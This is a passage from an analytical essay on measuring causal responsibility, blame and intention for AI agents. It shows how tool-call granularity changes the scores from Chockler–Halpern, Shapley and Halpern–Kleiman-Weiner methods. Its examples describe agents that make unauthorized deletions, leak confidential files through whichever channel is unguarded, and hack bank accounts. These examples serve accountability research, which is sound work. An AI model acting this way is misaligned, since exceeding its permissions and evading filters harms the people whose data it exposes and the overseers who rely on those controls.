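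SABench compares the agent's changes with a list of permissions, so it requires neither a no-op nor an assumption about later behaviour. Its main result is also less sensitive to the choice of unit, because a run with five unauthorized deletions counts once whether the agent used five calls or one script. The total of 421 unauthorized changes across 337 runs could still depend on whether the program records a bulk deletion as one change or five.

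## Responsibility: how blame moves when steps are merged or split

Several standard measures of how responsible an agent, or one of its steps, is for a harm also depend on how many steps the run contains.

Whether an action caused a harm depends on what happened. Whether someone is answerable for it also depends on roles and rules, since a company may have to pay for what its software did. Blame depends on what the person knew and could have done instead. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman alone causes the death, so his degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0. But if each thinks he has a one-in-ten chance of holding the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

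"Responsibility" here measures how decisive an action was. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, so a high degree of responsibility doesn't show that anyone did wrong.

### Testing for a cause

Under the simplest test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when there is a backup. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. The bottle would have broken anyway, but her throw still caused it to break.

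Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a test that handles such cases. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, state a version with three conditions:

- The action and the outcome both happened.
- If we hold certain other facts as they actually were and change the action, the outcome doesn't happen.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing could together count as the cause of a fire.

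In Suzy's case, we hold fixed the fact that Billy didn't throw. Without her rock, the bottle then survives.

A causation test that holds later facts fixed can give odd results when those facts depend on the action we are changing. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives an example. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. If we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote to the wine too, the victim lives. The test therefore counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, even though the assassin would have responded to the antidote in the wine by poisoning the water.

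Under the definition that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose, only the poisoning counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, a filter that guards email did not cause a leak through a file upload if the agent always picks whichever channel is unguarded. In simulated card games, correcting for this and a related problem changed the players' degrees of responsibility, with the maximum total change ranging from 50% to 112% depending on the method.

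### Four copies of one file

Suppose an agent emails the same confidential file to an outsider in four separate calls, and any one of them is enough to cause the harm. No single call passes the simplest test. Chockler and Halpern use an earlier version of Halpern and Pearl's test, which also lets us change other facts, and they count the changes. The degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

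where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on this action. (An action that isn't a cause gets 0.) Here three other calls would have to disappear before the remaining one became decisive, so each call gets 1/4. If the agent attaches all four copies to one message, nothing else has to change, and the message gets 1. The outsider receives the same four copies either way.

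The four quarters add up to 1, but degrees of responsibility don't have to. In an election won 11–0, each voter has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before that voter could change the result. If the agent instead sends the file in four parts, all of which the outsider needs, each call has a degree of 1, for a total of 4.

A low degree of responsibility can be a sign of redundancy. Chockler and Halpern describe using the measure to check programs. If three states of a system each satisfy a requirement, each gets 1/3, and the system can lose any two and still meet the requirement. For the leaking agent, a degree of 1/4 means that a filter could stop three of the calls without preventing the harm, which is useful for an engineer to know but does not excuse the agent.

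Giving each call a responsibility of 1/4 also assumes that the order of the calls doesn't matter. In another version of the rock example, Suzy and Billy both throw, and Suzy's rock arrives first. If the model records only who threw, each has a responsibility of 1/2, but if it also records whose rock hit, Suzy has 1 and Billy has 0. (Suzy's drops back to 1/2 if the modeller rules out the case where Billy, whose aim is perfect, throws and misses.) So if the leak is complete as soon as the first email arrives, a model that records arrivals can give the first call 1 and the other three 0.

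Dividing one voter's action can even change another voter's responsibility. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives an example in which one voter controls 8 votes, another controls 3, and both support the winner. If each must cast all their votes together, the smaller voter makes no difference and has responsibility 0. If the larger voter may split the 8 votes, one change, to a 4–4 split, makes the smaller voter decisive, and that voter's responsibility is 1/2. If the 8 votes are separate actions, three of them must change to make the smaller voter decisive, and the responsibility is 1/4. The same choice about how to divide an action arises when one agent exposes eight customer records in a bulk call and another exposes three.

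Halpern considers other formulas, such as giving variables different weights or counting how many of the possible changes would make an action decisive, which gives the smaller voter 3/8. He accepts that there may be no single right model, and thinks it is an advantage of the definition that it leads people to argue about which model fits the world better. This works well when they disagree about facts, such as whether votes can be split, but helps less when they agree on everything in an agent's log and disagree only about whether to treat a bulk call as one action or eight.

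Counting how many actions would have to change can also lower an agent's degree of responsibility because it had a backup plan. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe an assassin who has two chances to poison someone's water and uses the first. If he would not have used the second, his degree of responsibility is 1. If he would have used it whenever the water was still clean, two actions have to change, and his degree falls to 1/2. Their method leaves the agent's own later actions out of the count, so his degree is 1 in both cases. Likewise, an agent would not be less responsible for an email because it retries when sending fails.

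### Sharing harm between steps

Unlike Chockler and Halpern's measure, the Shapley value divides a fixed total. To calculate it, we begin with every step replaced and restore the actual steps one at a time in a random order. A step's value is the average amount by which restoring it raises the chance of harm:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

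Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ steps, and $v(S)$ is the chance of harm when the steps in $S$ stay as they were and the others are replaced.

Suppose an agent exports customer data to a folder and then makes the folder public. Neither step does any harm without the other. If we remove both steps and restore them in random order, whichever comes last completes the harm. Each step comes last half the time, so each gets 1/2 of the blame.

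Now suppose the log records the export as three necessary calls: one queries the database, one writes the file and one moves it to the folder. There are now four steps, and each comes last a quarter of the time, so each gets 1/4. The export's total share has risen from 1/2 to 3/4, and the share for publishing the folder has fallen to 1/4, although the agent did the same things.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) lists two properties that make this kind of division seem fair. Efficiency means the shares add up to the whole amount available, and symmetry means equal contributors get equal shares. Symmetry causes the shift here because it treats each of the export's three calls as equal to the publishing call. We could instead divide the harm equally between exporting and publishing, then divide the export's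 half among its three calls, giving each 1/6. But we would first have to decide that those three calls belong together.

The result also depends on the reference action. Suppose that resampling the query or the publishing call would always produce a harmless call, but that the agent always writes and moves the file after the harmful query. If we replace steps by resampling them, the writing and moving calls never make a difference, because the agent makes them again whenever the harmful query stays. They get 0, and the query gets the export's full share of 1/2. If we replace steps with no-ops, all three calls are necessary and the export gets 3/4 again. So splitting an action changes its share only if its parts could have gone differently on their own.

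Shah tested the Shapley calculation, with resampling, on an artificial run whose outcome was bad only if two particular steps both failed. The program assigned blame of 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and about 0 to a third, irrelevant step. The total was 0.909, and the exact total was 0.91.

The exact total is below 1 because two resampled steps sometimes both fail again. If each had a 0.3 chance of failing again, the total would be $1-0.3^2=0.91$, and each step's exact share would be 0.455. Measuring the steps one at a time counts some of the harm twice. With the same 0.3 chance, resampling the first step also resamples the second and prevents 91% of the bad outcomes, while resampling only the second prevents 70%. A different list of steps would have different correct shares.

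### Blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner bring in what the agent could have done instead. For an action $a$, an alternative $a'$ and a bad outcome $\varphi$, they calculate how much more likely $a$ made the outcome:

$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi}=\max\big(0,\;P(\varphi\mid a)-P(\varphi\mid a')\big)$$

I write $P(\varphi\mid a)$ for the probability of $\varphi$ if the agent is made to do $a$. They then reduce this number if the alternative would have cost the agent more, and take the largest result:

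$$db_N(a,\varphi)=\max_{a'}\;\delta_{a,a',\varphi}\,\frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),0)}{N}$$

Here $c$ is the expected cost of an action, and $N$ is a number larger than any of these costs. A larger $N$ gives cost less weight. The cost term explains why we don't usually blame Bob for letting Tom die when Bob could have saved him only by giving up his own life.

Suppose an agent's email has a 90% chance of causing a leak. If the only alternative on the list is a different address with a 60% chance, the email's blameworthiness is 0.3, assuming equal costs. Now add the option of asking a manager first, which has a 10% chance of a leak and an extra cost of 2. With $N=10$, the email's blameworthiness rises to $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. Adding a worse alternative leaves it at 0.64, because blameworthiness is a maximum over the listed alternatives, and lengthening the list can't lower the maximum. If a new alternative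 is costly enough to require a larger $N$, the reductions for cost only get smaller.

A longer list of alternatives can therefore make an agent look more blameworthy but never less. If the list includes every string of tokens a model could have written, it will nearly always contain some harmless output that takes little effort, so almost any harmful message will look about as blameworthy as possible. As with Saru's keyboard, we need to exclude alternatives the agent had no real ability to choose.

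Unlike adding alternatives to the list, replacing one with its more specific versions can lower blameworthiness. Suppose an email is certain to cause a leak, and the only alternative is to hold it back. If the agent held it back, half the time it would ask a manager, which prevents the leak at a cost of 9. Otherwise it would upload the file publicly, which leaks it anyway at a cost of 0. With $N=10$, holding the email back prevents half the leaks at an average cost of 4.5, so blameworthiness is $0.5\times0.55=0.275$. If we list the two versions separately, asking gives $1\times0.1=0.1$ and uploading gives 0. The maximum falls to 0.1 because the original alternative combined the benefit of asking with the low cost of uploading. Changing the set of alternatives can therefore raise or lower blame.

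Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also discuss a group of fishermen who together destroy a fish stock. A fisherman who justifiably expects the others to overfish has little blameworthiness, because his restraint would hardly help. If we treat the whole group as one agent, its blameworthiness is close to 1, because the group could have acted differently.

The leaking agent's four emails are like the fishermen. If the agent will send the other three anyway, leaving out any one email changes nothing, so each has a blameworthiness of 0. The next table compares the measures, ignoring costs and assuming that the alternative to each call is no call.

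| Measure | Four calls, any one sufficient | Four calls, all necessary | One message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's responsibility | 1/4 each | 1 each | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/4 each | 1/4 each | 1 |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness | 0 each | 1 each | 1 |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assign praise by comparing an action with a single default, typically doing nothing. Otherwise Bob would deserve praise for Tom's survival simply because Bob could have shot him. Praise therefore doesn't grow with the list of alternatives in the way blame does, but assigning it requires a no-op or some other standard of ordinary behaviour.

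The formula also doesn't specify whose probabilities to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not let a drunk driver rely on his own low estimate of the risk. For a language-model agent, we could resample to estimate how often harm follows, but this would not show what the agent expected or should have expected.

### Intention without a list of actions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention using an explicit "action variable", whose values are the actions the agent can choose, and a utility function, which measures how much the agent values each outcome. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something by its action if it would have no reason to prefer that action were the effect guaranteed anyway. A language-model agent comes without a list of actions or a known utility function.

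*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to whole policies. It also proposes a test that uses only behaviour, in which we guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. If it does, the outcome was among its reasons. For example, we could tell the leaking agent that the outsider already has the file. If it then stops sending copies, that is some evidence that it was sending them to give the outsider the file.

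Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, treating each complete message as one decision. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call an emergency number. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin. By their test, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user. In another example, the system prompt told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple".

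The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. More likely, the added sentence revealed what the text was about and gave the model a new reason to refuse.

So we can test for something like intention without an action variable, but we still have to choose a unit. Ward and colleagues' framework allows only one decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy, and they leave sequences of decisions to later work. They also prove that the behavioural test matches their definition in terms of beliefs and goals only for a system that responds optimally to every change and never changes its behaviour without a gain. Language models don't meet this condition. Almost any added sentence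 slightly alters a model's token probabilities, so if every difference counted as a change of policy, nearly every outcome would count as intended. We therefore have to choose which differences matter, much as Pona and colleagues have to choose categories of meaning.

Merging or splitting *outcomes* can change the verdict too. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where hitting one man will stop it before it kills five others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the person intended to hit the man but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, and that the person intended to kill him if the model has only a variable for his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model.

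Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes numerical measures of agency and intention for examining harm after it occurs. These measures apply to agents in Markov decision processes, so anyone using them on a language model would first have to decide what counts as an action.

### How people divide causes between users and AI

People's judgments also change when a description divides an AI system into parts. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. Each participant read a story in which an AI system or a person hacked bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses and how much blame it deserved.

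In the first study, a user asked the AI to make money, and the AI chose to do so by hacking. The 50 participants gave the AI an average rating of 80.4 for causing the losses and the user 42.2. The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, the user received 82.0 for causing the losses and the AI 62.2. When the AI chose the means, it received 79.5 and the user 50.9. The ratings hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal.

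In the third study, the human and the AI swapped roles. When one told the other to hack the accounts, participants rated the human as more of a cause, whether the human gave or received the instruction. When the instruction was only to make money, participants gave the higher rating to whichever one chose to hack. A fourth study added a developer who had skipped or ignored safety tests. This lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged.

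The fifth study split the AI into a language model, which planned the hacking, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the split made a large difference to the user's ratings:

| Party | Cause, AI as one system | Cause, AI in two parts | Blame, AI as one system | Blame, AI in two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 50.9 | 25.0 | 49.7 | 28.2 |
| AI system | 79.5 | – | 73.7 | – |
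| Language model | – | 68.7 | – | 69.9 |
| Agentic tool | – | 78.4 | – | 79.3 |

The user's rating as a cause halved, even though participants had not been told that the ratings must add up to a fixed total. Splitting has a similar effect on Shapley values. If the user and the AI are both necessary, each gets 1/2, and splitting the AI into two necessary parts reduces the user's share to 1/3. But the split made little difference when the user had ordered the hacking, so participants were not simply dividing responsibility by the number of parties.

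The evidence that splitting the AI affects ratings is also indirect. The one-system and two-part ratings come from separate studies with different participants, whose average ages were about 38 and 45. The two-part story also described the AI's work in more detail, which could have drawn attention away from the user. Carro and Lagnado conclude that splitting the AI lowered its rating as a cause, but they compare the whole system with the language model alone, and the agentic tool's rating was almost the same as the whole system's.

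### The whole agent as the unit

One could reply that responsibility belongs to the whole agent, or to the developer or company that deployed it, and never to a tool call. This reply is attractive if, as Keshet argues, a language model can't be responsible at all.

This settles some of the disputes. If one agent sent all four copies of the file, it was fully decisive for the leak, whether it used four calls or one message. The four blameworthiness scores of 0 also no longer matter, because the relevant alternative is to send nothing, just as the fishermen's alternative was to agree to fish less.

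Mu and Najib show how to divide harm between whole agents. Two cars approach an icy junction, and neither brakes. If the cars had braked, the first would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60%. With both cars doing their best, the chance of a crash would have been $0.2\times0.6=0.12$, which leaves 0.88 to divide. If only the second car had braked, the chance would have been 0.6, and if only the first had, 0.2. The Shapley value gives the first car

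$$\tfrac12(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.2)=0.64$$

and the second 0.24. The first car gets more because its braking was more likely to work. Dividing either car's behaviour into more steps has no effect on these numbers, since Mu and Najib assign responsibility to each car's whole strategy.

Other ways of judging whole agents still depend on the number of steps. One formula that Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss gives an agent $m/k$, where $k$ is the number of actions that must change to prevent the harm and $m$ is how many of them are the agent's own. Suppose agent A leaks a file in one call and agent B leaks the same file in three, and any one call is enough to leak it. All four calls must change to prevent the leak, so A gets 1/4 and B gets 3/4. If B puts its three copies into one message, each agent gets 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues designed their own method so that an agent can't reduce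 its responsibility by adding actions that would have to change. But their method gives the same fractions in this case, so B can reduce its responsibility by combining actions.

Judging whole agents also requires deciding where one agent ends and another begins. A company might describe its product as one agent, as a model with tools, or as a team of ten agents that share a model. This choice can change Mu and Najib's shares, and Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that it could also influence a jury. Developers and companies are easier to count, but their decisions can also take different forms. Releasing an agent may look excusable if the only alternative is not releasing it, which might be very costly. It may look much worse if the alternatives include releasing the agent with a limit on outgoing email.

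Even when everyone agrees that the company is responsible for the leak, its engineers need to know which calls a filter has to stop. If a contract sets a penalty for each unauthorized disclosure, the company and its customer may also disagree about whether four emails count as four disclosures or one.
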